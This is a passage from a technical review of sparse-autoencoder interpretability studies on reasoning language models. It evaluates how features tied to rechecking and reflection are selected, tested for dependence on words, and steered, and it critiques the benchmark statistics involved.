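Two tests were poor measures of SAE quality. Spurious correlation removal trains a classifier that confuses two properties, such as profession and gender, then checks whether removing a few features fixes the confusion. On the artificial data, a perfect SAE scored lower on this test than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether removing features damages the classifier for one category but not the others. At its usual setting, its scores had essentially no correlation with how well an SAE had found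 the true features. When more features were removed, scores on both tests fell as training went on, which would wrongly suggest that an untrained SAE is better.

The most reliable test trains classifiers on a handful of SAE features, using 113 datasets. Its score changed so little when the test was repeated that a difference of 0.008 between two SAEs is meaningful. But similar SAEs were hard to tell apart even with this test. Chanin trained four versions of an SAE that differed in a single setting, with three seeds each, and only 7 of 34 measures showed differences between the versions that stood out from random variation. Four of those seven measured reconstruction.

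The language-model tests mostly used the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B without chain of thought, so the exact figures may not apply to late layers of an RL-trained model. Even so, a small gain on a general benchmark is probably a weak reason to prefer one SAE over another. A better test would train each SAE with several seeds and compare them on the question being studied, such as whether their features predict when the model will recheck its work in new traces.

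### Comparing with simpler methods

An SAE has to do something better than methods that need far less work. For example, it could be tested on using the activation at the end of a step to predict whether the next step will be a recheck. The comparisons listed in the table could all use the same labelled steps.

| Method | How it works | What a tie with the SAE would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Random SAE | Random directions, thresholds adjusted to the same L0 | The result comes from searching many features |
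| Difference of means | Average activation before rechecks minus the average before other steps | One direction from labelled data is enough |
| Linear probe | A classifier with one learned weight per dimension | The information is easy to find without a dictionary |
| Single neurons | The best MLP neurons at or below the layer | The model's own units already separate the cases |

The comparison with a random SAE matters because a dictionary has so many features that some can match the labels by chance. With 200 labelled steps and 65,536 independent features unrelated to rechecking, the best feature would still correlate at about 0.3 with the labels. Scoring the chosen feature on new traces removes most of this effect, and the random SAE shows how much remains.

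Existing evidence raises doubts about SAEs. Chanin's review includes a 2026 study in which random baselines matched trained SAEs on automatic explanations, classification and targeted edits. Galichin and several of his co-authors on the distilled Llama study also co-wrote the 2026 study. Other work in the review found that ordinary linear classifiers outperformed classifiers on SAE features, including when labels were scarce or noisy, and that prompting and differences of means were better than SAEs for steering.

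These comparisons need labels, however, and a linear probe for rechecking can only find what the researcher thought to label. The best reason to train an SAE seems to be that it can suggest states nobody had in mind. Once it has suggested one, a probe may well be better at detecting it.

Neurons don't need labels either, and Arora and colleagues found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAEs do. If this also holds for RL-trained models, neurons have clear advantages, because they need no extra training, don't change with the random seed, and leave no reconstruction error. Each neuron adds a fixed direction to the residual stream, so its direct logit effect is as easy to calculate as a feature's. But a neuron shows only what one MLP adds at one layer. Doubt about an earlier result might build up from attention and from dozens of neurons at different depths, and a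 late-layer SAE could represent the total as a single feature. For a particular behaviour, this can be tested by measuring whether that feature predicts rechecks in new traces better than a small group of neurons does.

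## Finding features of reasoning and testing what they respond to

Before researchers can test whether a feature predicts rechecks, they have to find it among tens of thousands of others. They usually rank all the features by some measure and examine the top hundred or so more closely. Most of these measures rely on the wording of reasoning traces, so they tend to pick features that respond to wording. It is harder to find out whether such a feature responds to anything else.

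### Ranking features by ten words

Galichin and colleagues began by looking for words that were much more frequent in R1's traces than in ordinary written solutions to the same problems. They removed most words that are also common in books, then chose ten terms by hand: "alternatively", "hmm", "maybe", "wait", "perhaps", "let me", "therefore", "however", "but" and "another". They counted "but" and "another" only when capitalised, because the lowercase forms mostly appear outside reasoning.

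To test whether these words matter, Galichin and colleagues prevented their distilled Llama model from writing them. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 53.3% to 20.0% (from 16 to 6 of 30 problems). Banning the same number of randomly chosen words lowered it only to 48.6% on average. The difference was smaller on MATH-500, where accuracy was 86.6% with the original words banned and 89.4% with random words banned. The words therefore seem to contribute to this model's accuracy, although a ban also forces it to write in an unfamiliar way, which could itself lower accuracy.

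Their measure, ReasonScore, compares how active a feature is near these words with how active it is elsewhere:

$$\text{ReasonScore}_i=\frac{\mu(i,D_R)}{\sum_j\mu(j,D_R)}\,H_i^{\alpha}-\frac{\mu(i,D_{\neg R})}{\sum_j\mu(j,D_{\neg R})}$$

$D_R$ contains the activations near the ten words, from two tokens before each word to three tokens after it, and $D_{\neg R}$ contains all the others. $\mu(i,D)$ is the average strength of feature $i$ on a set of activations. The first fraction is the feature's share of all feature activity near the words, and the last fraction is its share elsewhere. The subtraction keeps features that are equally active everywhere from scoring high.

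The factor $H_i$ is an entropy penalty, which lowers the score of features that respond to only a few of the words:

$$H_i=-\frac{1}{\log 10}\sum_{r}p_i(r)\log p_i(r)$$

Here $p_i(r)$ is the share of the feature's activity near the ten words that occurs near word $r$. $H_i$ is 1 if the activity is spread evenly over all ten and 0 if it is all near one. The exponent $\alpha$, which Galichin and colleagues set to 0.7, controls how severe the penalty is.

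Suppose a feature accounts for 0.5% of all activity near the words and 0.1% elsewhere. If it is equally active near all ten words, its score is 0.5% − 0.1% = 0.4%. If it is active near only two of them, $H_i$ is 0.30, the first term shrinks to 0.22%, and the score is about 0.12%. A feature that is active only near "wait" scores −0.1%. ReasonScore therefore filters out detectors of a single word, but not features that respond to informal sentence openings in general, since most of the ten words often start a sentence.

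The window also combines the two positions before "wait" with the positions at and after it. A feature active before the word might reflect whatever leads the model to write it, while a feature active at the word or later could just be responding to its presence in the text. Calculating a separate score for each set of positions would be an easy improvement.

Galichin and colleagues calculated ReasonScore on 10 million tokens of R1's traces, using their SAE for layer 19 of 32, and kept the top 0.3% of features, or about 200. The scores decline smoothly around this cut-off, which the researchers chose partly because 200 features are few enough to read through. They then looked at examples of text that activated each feature and the tokens it promotes. To pass, a feature had to be active only where the relevant concept was reliably present, appear in varied problems, and promote tokens that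 make sense as part of reasoning.

Of the 200 candidates, 46 passed. Galichin and colleagues sorted the behaviour of these features into uncertainty, exploration of alternatives, and reflection on earlier steps. They found similar features in layer 19 of another reasoning model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B. But they didn't report how many of 200 randomly chosen features would have passed the same check, so it's hard to know how many of the 46 passed because they were judged leniently.

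### Asking a language model what a feature does

Automated interpretation replaces some of this reading with a language model's descriptions. Galichin and colleagues generated responses with their distilled model while strengthening or weakening one feature at a time, and used GPT-4o to describe what changed. GPT-4o then grouped the features by these descriptions, and people reviewed the groups. The groups include thoroughness, self-correction, checking of numbers and logical organisation, as well as a mixed group of five features.

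These descriptions don't always match the manual labels. Galichin and colleagues had labelled feature 61104 as uncertainty, but GPT-4o grouped it under conceptual depth and elaboration. Feature 25953 was an exploration feature in the manual check and a self-correction feature in the automated one. Both labels could be right, because the manual label describes where a feature is active and the automated one describes how the text changes when someone strengthens it. But GPT-4o's descriptions are based only on text, so if strengthening a feature adds phrases like "let me double-check", they can't establish whether the model is checking more carefully or only writing as if it were.

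### Contrasting reasoning with ordinary text

A second way to choose candidates needs no word list. Ma and colleagues compared feature activity on reasoning text with activity on general web text. Their reasoning text came from s1K, a set of 1,000 hard mathematics problems with detailed traces, and from General Inquiry, a broader set of questions with written reasoning. They took 1,000 samples from each source, limited each to 64 tokens, and recorded every feature's highest strength in each sample. They then ranked the features by Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations:

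$$d_i=\frac{\bar a_i^{\,\text{reasoning}}-\bar a_i^{\,\text{ordinary}}}{s_i}$$

If a feature's highest strength averages 12 on reasoning samples and 4 on ordinary ones, and the pooled standard deviation $s_i$ is 10, then $d$ is 0.8, which researchers usually call a large effect. Ma and colleagues kept the 100 features with the highest $d$ for each combination of model, layer and reasoning text. In layer 19 of the distilled Llama model, where they used Galichin and colleagues' SAE, the average $d$ of these features was 0.68 with s1K and 0.78 with General Inquiry.

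Ma and colleagues found mostly different features with the two reasoning collections. In the layers they compared in two Gemma-3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features were the same. A feature for reasoning in general should rank highly with both collections, so many of the selected features probably reflect the subject or style of one collection.

Other studies choose features by their effect on particular words. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) first keeps the features that most raise the scores of keywords for a reasoning strategy, which removes over 99% of them, and then ranks the rest by how well they control the strategy. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, looked at the position just before "wait" and estimated how much each feature contributed to the probability of that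 word. If $M$ is the total probability of all spellings of "wait", the estimate for feature $j$ is

$$\hat m_j=f_j\,\big(d_j\cdot\nabla_x M\big)$$

where $f_j$ is the feature's strength and $d_j$ its decoder direction. The gradient $\nabla_x M$ describes how $M$ responds to small changes in the activation. This resembles the direct logit effect, but it also includes what the remaining layers do with the feature.

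Troitskii and colleagues applied the method to a crosscoder, an SAE trained jointly on two models, here the distilled Llama model and its base model at layer 15 of 32. The 50 features that raised "wait" the most were mostly active on tokens such as "wait" and "But", and strengthening many of them just produced strings of "wait". The 50 that lowered it the most were more varied, including one active on full stops at the end of the reasoning and another active on final answers. Searching only for features that promote "wait" would miss those involved in deciding when to stop.

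### Words or reasoning?

All these methods could select features that detect particular words rather than reasoning. Reasoning traces contain more reasoning than web text, but they also contain more instances of "wait", "let me" and "therefore", so a feature that only detects such words would separate the two kinds of text very well. Strengthening that feature might even make the model write more rechecks, because a model that has just written "wait" tends to write a recheck next.

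Ma and colleagues therefore set three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. It must be reliably more active on reasoning than on other text, stay inactive on non-reasoning text that contains phrases typical of reasoning, and remain active when the reasoning is reworded.

They addressed the first criterion by selecting features with Cohen's d. For the second, they inserted the tokens that most activated a feature into ordinary web text, a test they call token injection. They tried eight insertion methods, such as placing three tokens at the start or inserting a common three-token phrase, and used whichever had the largest effect. They compared 500 samples with insertions to 500 without, again measuring the difference with Cohen's d. A value of 0.8 or more counted as a strong response, 0.5 to 0.8 as medium, and 0.2 to 0.5 as weak.

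Across 14 main combinations of model, layer and reasoning text, between 45% and 90% of the candidates responded at least weakly. The range was 43% to 96% across eight further combinations, which used three more models and two other ranking measures. The weak responses are less persuasive, since two bell-shaped distributions overlap by about 92% at $d=0.2$.

Comparing means can also make the match with reasoning text look closer than it is. In layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, inserting tokens raised the candidates' mean strength from 417 to 550, almost the 558 they reached on reasoning text from s1K. But their median strength rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text, so a few very strong responses may account for much of the match.

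For the third criterion, Ma and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, try to refute each remaining feature. Given the tokens and passages that most activated the feature, Gemini proposed a pattern that the feature might detect. It then wrote ordinary text containing that pattern and paraphrases of the reasoning without it. Ordinary text counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature at more than half of its highest strength on reasoning, and a paraphrase counted if it activated the feature at less than 5% of that strength. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind, and then classified the feature using all the evidence.

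One feature in layer 22 of Gemma-3-4B-Instruct was active on a passage about how to explain attention mechanisms. Gemini generated the hypothesis that the feature detects phrases of the form "to do this, I first need to". Directions for tourists visiting a ruined temple activated the feature strongly, while a paraphrase of the original passage without those phrases didn't.

Ma and colleagues analysed 248 features in this way in the main experiments and 126 in the additional ones, and none passed. The distilled Llama model was the only reasoning model they tested. Its results for 100 candidates from each reasoning collection were:

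| Reasoning text | Strong response | Medium | Weak | No clear response | Analysed with Gemini | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1K | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 | 20 | 0 |
| General Inquiry | 25 | 14 | 20 | 41 | 20 | 0 |

In the two sets, 77% and 59% of the candidate features responded to inserted tokens. Gemini's confidence was lower for this model than for most others. It rejected 19 of the 20 General Inquiry features with high confidence, but only 14 of the 20 from s1K. The two sets also included 24 features that showed no clear response and received no further analysis.

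### Why sparsity could favour words

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for these failures. The word "wait" looks much the same every time, but the reasoning that goes with it may concern a sign error, a misread question or a better method. Suppose the activation contains a cue of size $a$ in one direction, plus variation of total size $b$ spread evenly over $n$ other directions. Suppose also that the SAE already has the right directions and only has to choose the strengths.

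An L1 penalty moves the amount in each direction towards zero by $\lambda/2$ and sets anything smaller than that to zero. It can therefore remove many small amounts while only slightly reducing a single large cue.

Suppose the cue has size 1, the variation also has total size 1 but is spread over 100 directions, and the threshold $\lambda/2$ is 0.2. The cue is reduced to 0.8. The typical amount in each of the other directions is only $1/\sqrt{100}=0.1$, so only the roughly 5% of amounts that exceed 0.2 remain nonzero, and each of those is also reduced by 0.2.

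To find how much remains overall, let $u$ be the threshold divided by the typical amount in one direction, here 0.2 / 0.1 = 2. If the amounts follow a normal distribution, the share of the variation's energy (its squared size) that survives is

$$2\big[(1+u^2)(1-\Phi(u))-u\,\phi(u)\big]\;\le\;\frac{2\phi(u)}{u}$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi(u)$ is the probability of a value below $u$. The simpler expression on the right is the bound in Ma and colleagues' theorem. At $u=2$ it equals $\phi(2)$, or about 5.4%, and the exact share is only about 1.2%. The cue keeps 64% of its energy (0.8²). The cue and the variation started out equal, but the SAE's output now consists almost entirely of the cue.

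This result depends heavily on how widely the reasoning is spread:

| Directions sharing the variation | Typical amount in each | Energy that survives |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 25 | 0.2 | 15% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.2% |

If the model represents doubt about an earlier result in a handful of directions, an SAE could keep much of it. The theorem assumes that this doubt is spread across many directions but doesn't provide evidence that it is.

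Shrinkage also causes much of the effect. Galichin and colleagues' SAE used an L1 penalty, so the calculation fits it fairly well. The Gemma SAEs use JumpReLU, which leaves values above the threshold at full size. With 100 directions and the same threshold of 0.2, about 26% of the energy would survive instead of 1.2%, so the cue would still dominate, but by much less. Ma and colleagues present the theory as motivation for their experiments and don't claim that it describes how SAEs learn.

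### How much the failures show

The criteria may be too strict, and some of the counterexamples support this. For one feature, the supposedly ordinary text included a passage on reviewing a novel, in which the reviewer first needs to identify the author's objectives, which is arguably planning. Some paraphrases also replaced a person's thinking through a question with a plain statement of the conclusions. A feature for planning one's next step should be active on the original and inactive on the paraphrase, but this test would count that difference against it.

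It's unclear whether any feature can pass, because Ma and colleagues didn't report trying their procedure on a feature with a well-established meaning, such as one for a particular language. If Gemini could also find three counterexamples of each kind for that feature, the result of zero out of 374 would be much less informative.

The short samples are another limitation. A state such as doubt about a result from 1,500 tokens earlier can't arise normally in a 64-token sample, so the experiment could only select features that respond to something nearby, which is often a word.

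Reasoning may also involve many features at once, so that no single feature passes the tests, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. Yang and colleagues note that a single token may not hold enough information about a whole step, and *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) states that features for concepts often become active at scattered positions in a text. A fair test of this reply would be to train a classifier on a small group of features and put the whole group through the same insertions and paraphrases. If the group also fails, the reply is much weaker.

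Ma and colleagues tested features they had selected with a contrastive method. They didn't test Galichin and colleagues' 46 features as a set, though they used the same SAE and the two sets may overlap. ReasonScore relies on words even more explicitly than Cohen's d does, so there's little reason to expect the 46 to do better. But the SAE already exists, so testing them would take only a few hours on one GPU.

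The results are strong evidence that a difference in activity between reasoning and ordinary text isn't enough to identify a reasoning feature. They are much weaker evidence that an SAE can't contain one, especially for a reasoning model trained directly with reinforcement learning, because the only reasoning model tested was distilled.

### What to expect in the final layers

The deepest layer Ma and colleagues tested was layer 27 of 34 in Gemma-3-4B-Instruct. Features closer to the output tend to have a different role. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) sampled 100 features from every layer of two general models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and gave each feature two scores. The input score is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that are also among the 20 tokens its direction favours most. The output score measures how much more likely those 20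 tokens become after a neutral prompt when the feature is strengthened.

In the first half of both models, input scores were typically high and output scores close to zero. In the last third, the pattern was reversed. In the middle layers, both scores were low. A feature in layer 8, for example, was active on the word "primary" and favoured that word, but strengthening the feature didn't make the model write about the subject. A feature in layer 22 favoured "hair" without being active on it, and strengthening the feature led to fluent sentences about hair.

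This causes the same problem for token injection as for the token-concentration ratio. If a late feature promotes "Wait" but is active on full stops, the test would insert full stops into web text, the feature would respond little, and it would be classed as dependent on context. Token injection could therefore underestimate how many late features depend on words.

The objection about words also changes near the output. A recheck usually begins when the model writes something like "Wait", so a feature that raises the score of "Wait" may be part of the decision to backtrack. In the last layer's output, such a feature can influence the rest of the trace only through the next token's scores. Accuracy fell sharply when Galichin and colleagues banned their ten words, which suggests that such word choices matter, at least in the distilled model. But the feature may be only the last step of the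 decision, and the reason for backtracking, such as a mismatch between two results, may appear only in earlier layers.

"Wait" also has more than one use. *Oops, Wait* (2026) divides its occurrences by whether they come before or after the point in a trace where the probability of the answer suddenly jumps. Before the jump, "wait" tends to introduce a reconsideration or extension of the reasoning, and after it, a double-check or restatement. A feature that is equally strong before both uses, and before "wait" in a story about a bus stop, probably just promotes the word. A feature that is active only before reconsiderations would be more interesting, particularly if the model gives "Wait" the same probability in all the cases compared, since otherwise the feature might just reflect how likely the word is.

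When removing a late feature has no effect, the result is hard to interpret. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied features tied to a single word in six models, including the distilled Llama model. Removing such a feature usually lowered the score of its word. In early layers the removal disrupted the layers that followed, while in late layers it changed the output directly.

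The effect also depended on the SAE. With SAEs from the Llama Scope collection, the word returned to within twice its original rank 96% to 98% of the time, so a word ranked 5th would end up 10th or better. Other parts of the model or dictionary apparently made up for the loss. Removing features found by SAEs from other collections was harder to compensate for. The model may therefore use the information a "Wait" feature carries even if removing that feature changes nothing.

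Galichin and colleagues matched their 200 candidates from layer 19 with features in other layers by comparing when each was active. In layer 23, 60.5% had a close match, against 31% of randomly chosen features. In layer 13, the figures were 33.5% and 15%. Many of the signals behind these candidates therefore seem to persist for at least four layers, which isn't surprising, since the residual stream carries earlier contributions forward. The matching stopped at layer 23 of 32, so it doesn't show what happens in the final layers.

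### A checklist for a claimed reasoning feature

The following tests can be used at any layer and are adapted for late layers where needed. A feature that passed all of them would have much better support than any feature described so far.

1. Choose the feature on one set of traces and test it on another, with different subjects and problems. Report how it compares with the best feature from a random SAE that went through the same selection.

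2. Try to get the same result from the text alone. Nagilla and colleagues compared good and bad solutions using activations from layer 22 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier that knew only the length, whether the reasoning section was closed and whether there was a boxed answer reached an average score of 0.70, where 0.5 is chance, though its score varied a lot between splits of the data. The feature should add something to a classifier of this kind.

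3. Read examples from the whole range of the feature's strength, including weak activations, and list the tokens it promotes. The strongest examples often make a feature look more specific than it is.

4. Insert the tokens that activate the feature into ordinary text. For a late feature, also use ordinary passages in which the promoted word is likely for reasons unrelated to a mistake.

5. Compare different uses of the same word, such as a "wait" that reconsiders a step and one that introduces a routine double-check. Match the cases by the probability that the model gives to the word.

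6. Rewrite the reasoning in other words without removing the deliberation, and have people check that it is still there. Put a feature with a well-established meaning through the same procedure, to confirm that passing is possible.

7. Plant a mistake and change as little else as possible. For example, give the model two copies of a trace, one with "17 × 6 = 102." and one with "17 × 6 = 112.", and compare the feature's strength at the full stop. A feature for noticing mistakes should be stronger after the wrong line, across many kinds of mistake, even when the model goes on without writing "Wait".

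8. Repeat the test with a different random seed and a different type of SAE. If the feature doesn't reappear, check whether a group of features in the new dictionary carries the same information.

9. Remove the feature while the model is reasoning, and compare the effect with that of removing other features of similar strength that promote the same words. If rechecks become less frequent or less accurate only in the first case, the feature probably does more than help to choose a word.

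## Changing features while the model reasons

A feature's activity can match a behaviour closely even if the model doesn't use the feature. To test whether it does, researchers change the feature while the model generates a trace, then compare the text and the answer with those of an unedited run. Most of these experiments used distilled models. The results are easy to misread because almost any sufficiently strong edit will change the text.

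### Three ways to edit an activation

The most common edit adds the feature's decoder direction to the residual stream. Galichin and colleagues used

$$x'=x+\gamma\,f_i^{\max}\,d_i$$

where $f_i^{\max}$ is the feature's highest strength in a sample of reasoning traces and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the edit. The same vector goes in at every token, whether or not the feature was active there.

Projection changes only what the activation already contains. For a direction of length 1, the edit is

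$$x'=x+\beta\,(d_i\cdot x)\,d_i$$

With $\beta=-1$, it removes everything that points along $d_i$, and with $\beta=1$ it doubles that amount.

Scaling down multiplies the feature's strength by $1-\alpha$. Applied to the original activation, this gives

$$x'=x-\alpha f_i d_i$$

The toy activation (2.6, 0.8) from the introduction to SAEs shows how the edits differ. It consists of 2 units of doubt, with direction (1, 0), and 1 unit of multiplication, with direction (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the highest strength of doubt in the sample was 4.

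| Edit to the doubt feature | New activation |
|---|---|
| Add, with $\gamma=2$ | (10.6, 0.8) |
| Project out, with $\beta=-1$ | (0, 0.8) |
| Scale down to zero, with $\alpha=1$ | (0.6, 0.8) |

Projection also removed the 0.6 that multiplication contributed along the doubt direction, because the two directions overlap. Scaling down left multiplication intact, but it relies on the SAE's estimate of doubt's strength. If shrinkage had lowered that estimate from 2 to 1.5, 0.5 of doubt would have remained.

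Adding a direction can show that it is able to produce a behaviour, but not that the model normally uses it. With $\gamma=2$, the edit adds to every token twice the largest amount seen in the sample, which puts the model in a state it probably never reaches by itself. Removing a feature is a better test of whether the model relies on it. But if removing it changes nothing, other features may have compensated.

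Some researchers change the feature's strength and then decode all the features together, as Arad and colleagues did in their steering tests. This also replaces the original activation with the SAE's reconstruction, so the experiment needs a comparison run that uses the reconstruction without changing any feature.

### Accuracy when a feature is amplified

Galichin and colleagues amplified features at layer 19 of 32 in their distilled Llama model. They tested strengths from 1 to 8 on MATH-500 with ten features and settled on $\gamma=2$. They then amplified each of their 46 manually approved features, one at a time, on the same benchmark. Accuracy rose by at least half a point for nine features, changed little for 29 and fell by up to 4 points for eight.

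A fuller test covered the nine best features and feature 3942, which had shortened the traces. The model answered each problem four times, and the most common answer counted as its final answer. The test added GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The table gives the published results for seven of the ten features, with the average trace length in thousands of tokens in brackets.

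| Feature | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% (12.4) | 93.2% (3.9) | 50.0% (7.9) |
| 61104 | 66.7% (12.0) | 95.0% (3.6) | 53.0% (7.5) |
| 16441 | 60.0% (14.0) | 95.0% (4.1) | 54.0% (8.3) |
| 25953 | 60.0% (12.8) | 94.2% (4.2) | 53.0% (8.1) |
| 4395 | 56.7% (14.7) | 95.4% (4.1) | 52.0% (8.5) |
| 46691 | 56.7% (14.0) | 94.2% (4.2) | 54.0% (8.0) |
| 16778 | 56.7% (14.1) | 94.0% (4.7) | 51.0% (9.0) |
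| 3942 | 56.7% (11.1) | 93.0% (3.4) | 46.5% (6.7) |

Steering the uncertainty feature, 61104, gave the largest gain on AIME 2024, from 16 to 20 of 30 problems. Each score has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. If the two runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 12.5 points, only slightly less than the 13.3-point gain. Comparing the runs problem by problem is more sensitive, but it still doesn't establish that steering helped. Even if the steered model solved four extra problems and lost none, a split that one-sided would occur by chance one time in eight.

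This was also the best of several features, which makes a lucky score more likely. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models with 20 random seeds each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points on small benchmarks such as AIME 2024. Voting over four answers reduces this variation, but if the standard deviation were still 5 points, the best of ten features with no effect would be expected to score about 8 points above their average.

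Steering with each of the seven features gave a higher score than the unsteered run, by 5.8 points on average. All seven comparisons use the same unsteered run, so they are not independent evidence. If that run missed two problems by chance, every feature would appear to help.

MATH-500 has enough problems to give a more precise score, but Galichin and colleagues used it to choose both the strength and the features. The gain of 2.2 points for feature 4395, or 11 problems, may partly reflect that choice. They did not use GPQA Diamond to choose either. The largest gain on that benchmark was 4 points, and a single score on it has a standard error of about 3.6 points.

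Ma and colleagues used the same formula, also with $\gamma=2$, on Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, a general-purpose model. They amplified the three features at layer 22 of 48 that best separated reasoning from ordinary text. On AIME, the model solved 6, 3 and 8 of the 30 problems, compared with 8 without amplification. On GPQA, its score fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%.

Ma and colleagues describe these as minimal changes or losses, but the two largest drops on GPQA are much larger than sampling error. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so scores below that suggest that many responses ended without a usable answer. Ma and colleagues tried only one strength, which may have been too high for this model. The experiment doesn't support the idea that amplifying such features improves reasoning, but it doesn't rule out a benefit from weaker amplification.

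### Turning reflection up and down

Zhang and colleagues measured behaviour as well as accuracy. They averaged the decoder directions of features specific to reflection into a single vector at the last layer of their distilled 1.5B model. They applied the projection formula at the last token of each reasoning step. On AIME 2025, the number of reflection steps rose steadily with the strength of the edit.

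| $\beta$ | Amount along the direction, relative to normal | Reflection steps per problem |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | −0.5 | 58.6 |
| −1 | 0 | 73.6 |
| 0 | 1 | 90.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 131.0 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 166.9 |

(The paper's version of the formula has a minus sign, which would reverse the order of the results, but its worked example agrees with the order given here.)

A steady rise over five strengths is good evidence that the direction influences how often this model reflects. But removing the direction completely left 81% of the reflection steps, so most of them don't depend on it. The vector also affected reflection on other subjects, though less strongly. On GPQA Diamond, reflection steps rose from 53.2 to 62.8 with a positive edit and fell to 45.4 with a negative one.

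The large counts at high strengths may overstate the direct effect. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) inserted one "wait" into a trace from the same distilled model and found that the probability of further "wait"s rose about 100-fold over the next 20 positions. An edit that adds one "Wait" can therefore lead to several more, even if the edit has no further direct effect.

Zhang and colleagues also searched for a direction connected with confidence. They gave every decoder direction an adjustable weight and optimised the weights to make the model's next-token probabilities as concentrated as possible. Steering with the highest-weighted directions cut reflection steps from 90.5 to 33.8 per problem and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9. Reasoning steps began less often with "Wait" or "Alternatively" and more often with numbers and other parts of a calculation.

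Accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20.0%, a difference of one problem out of 30, which Zhang and colleagues rightly call insignificant. The lost reflection may still have been useful, because a single comparison on 30 problems could easily miss a real loss of 5 points. When *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) tested the same model without steering, the model's AIME 2025 score ranged from 16.7% to 30.0% over 16 seeds.

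### When an edit acts only on the next word

Because Zhang and colleagues edited the last layer's output, their edits could act only through the next token's scores. The mathematics shows how. Let $u_v$ again be the unembedding row for token $v$, and let $s(x)$ be the number by which the model divides the stream beforehand. Adding $a$ units of a direction $d$ changes the score of token $v$ to

$$\frac{u_v\cdot(x+a\,d)}{s(x+a\,d)}=\frac{s(x)}{s(x+a\,d)}\cdot\frac{u_v\cdot x}{s(x)}+\frac{a\,(u_v\cdot d)}{s(x+a\,d)}$$

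The first term is the original score multiplied by a factor that is the same for all tokens. The second term is a bonus or penalty for each token, and its pattern across the vocabulary doesn't depend on the problem.

Suppose the stream has length 100 and the edit adds a perpendicular vector of length 100. The new length is 141, so the original scores shrink to 71% of their size, and a lead of 4 for the best token becomes 2.8. With an edit of length 300, the lead shrinks to about 1.3, and the bonuses largely determine what the model writes. The same few tokens then score highest at almost every position. Arad and colleagues saw this kind of failure in Gemma-2, where strong steering on a feature for hair produced the word "hair" over and over.

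*Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* reports the most careful steering experiment at this depth. The researchers trained SAEs on the last layer of the distilled Llama model and of Qwen3-8B, which also learned to reason mainly by distillation. Using 50 responses to AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, they chose one feature for each of five strategies, such as backtracking or checking an answer by a different method. They then tested these features on 200 responses to AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, and on 200 from GPQA.

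In each test, the edit ran for 512 tokens, starting partway through an existing trace. Three language models voted on whether the steered continuation showed the strategy more clearly than the unsteered one. The table gives the average success rate over both steered models and all five strategies.

| Method | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the scores of keywords for the strategy | 41% | 49% |
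| Insert a written instruction into the trace | 43% | 51% |
| Add a difference-of-means vector | 62% | 72% |
| Add one SAE feature | 76% | 87% |

The researchers interpret the gap between 41% and 76% as evidence that the features represent strategies and don't just promote keywords. But if the SAE was trained on the last layer's output, the features can act only by changing token scores. A simpler explanation is that a feature adjusts scores across the whole vocabulary in a useful pattern, while the keyword method raises only a few. In one example, the keyword method made the model write "another" but keep testing values of the same variable, while the SAE feature made it begin with "Alternatively" and look for a new approach.

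Choosing different words can still improve the answer. In a second experiment, the researchers took traces that had ended in a wrong answer, added "wait" and let the model continue with or without steering. A small trained network chose which strategy to steer towards. The distilled Llama model corrected 33% of its wrong MATH-500 answers with steering, against 21% with "wait" alone. On AIME 2025, it corrected 6% and 1%. The steered words therefore seem to have led the model to better reasoning. Because the experiment included only wrong answers, it doesn't show how many correct answers the same steering would have made wrong.

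Changing features can also work before the last layer. In Qwen3-8B, features in the early layers controlled strategies poorly, but beyond about layer 20 of 36 their success was high and fairly stable. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found that difference-of-means vectors for backtracking and uncertainty had the most influence on the next token in the middle layers of distilled models. They steered at layer 12 of 32 in the Llama model and at layers 17 and 18 of 28 in the 1.5B Qwen model. On 50 new tasks, the vectors changed how much of the text showed each behaviour, but Venhoff and colleagues didn't measure accuracy.

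An edit in the middle of the model can also act through attention, without changing the words. Two extra runs would help to separate this effect from the effect of changed words. In one, the unedited model answers from the finished steered trace. In the other, the edited model answers from an unsteered trace. If the answer depends only on which trace the model receives, the edit worked through the words. If it also depends on whether the edit is switched on, the edit had an effect that didn't pass through the words.

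### Suppressing the most active features

Cheng and colleagues instead scaled down the three features with the highest total activation at layer 13 of 28 in their distilled Qwen model. They changed one feature at a time, only during the chain of thought, and tested four strengths, from a 10% reduction to complete removal. The table shows the changes they report, with densities per 1,000 tokens. "Reflective phrases" covers 16 expressions such as "wait" and "let me".

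| Measure | Feature 28634 | Feature 4416 | Feature 8893 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective phrases | +34.2 | −19.4 | −4.3 |
| LaTeX (mathematical markup) | −40.3 | −35.2 | −29.5 |
| Responses that kept a boxed final answer | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Output length | +454% | +410% | +107% |
| Share of words that are distinct | −63% | −37% | −42% |

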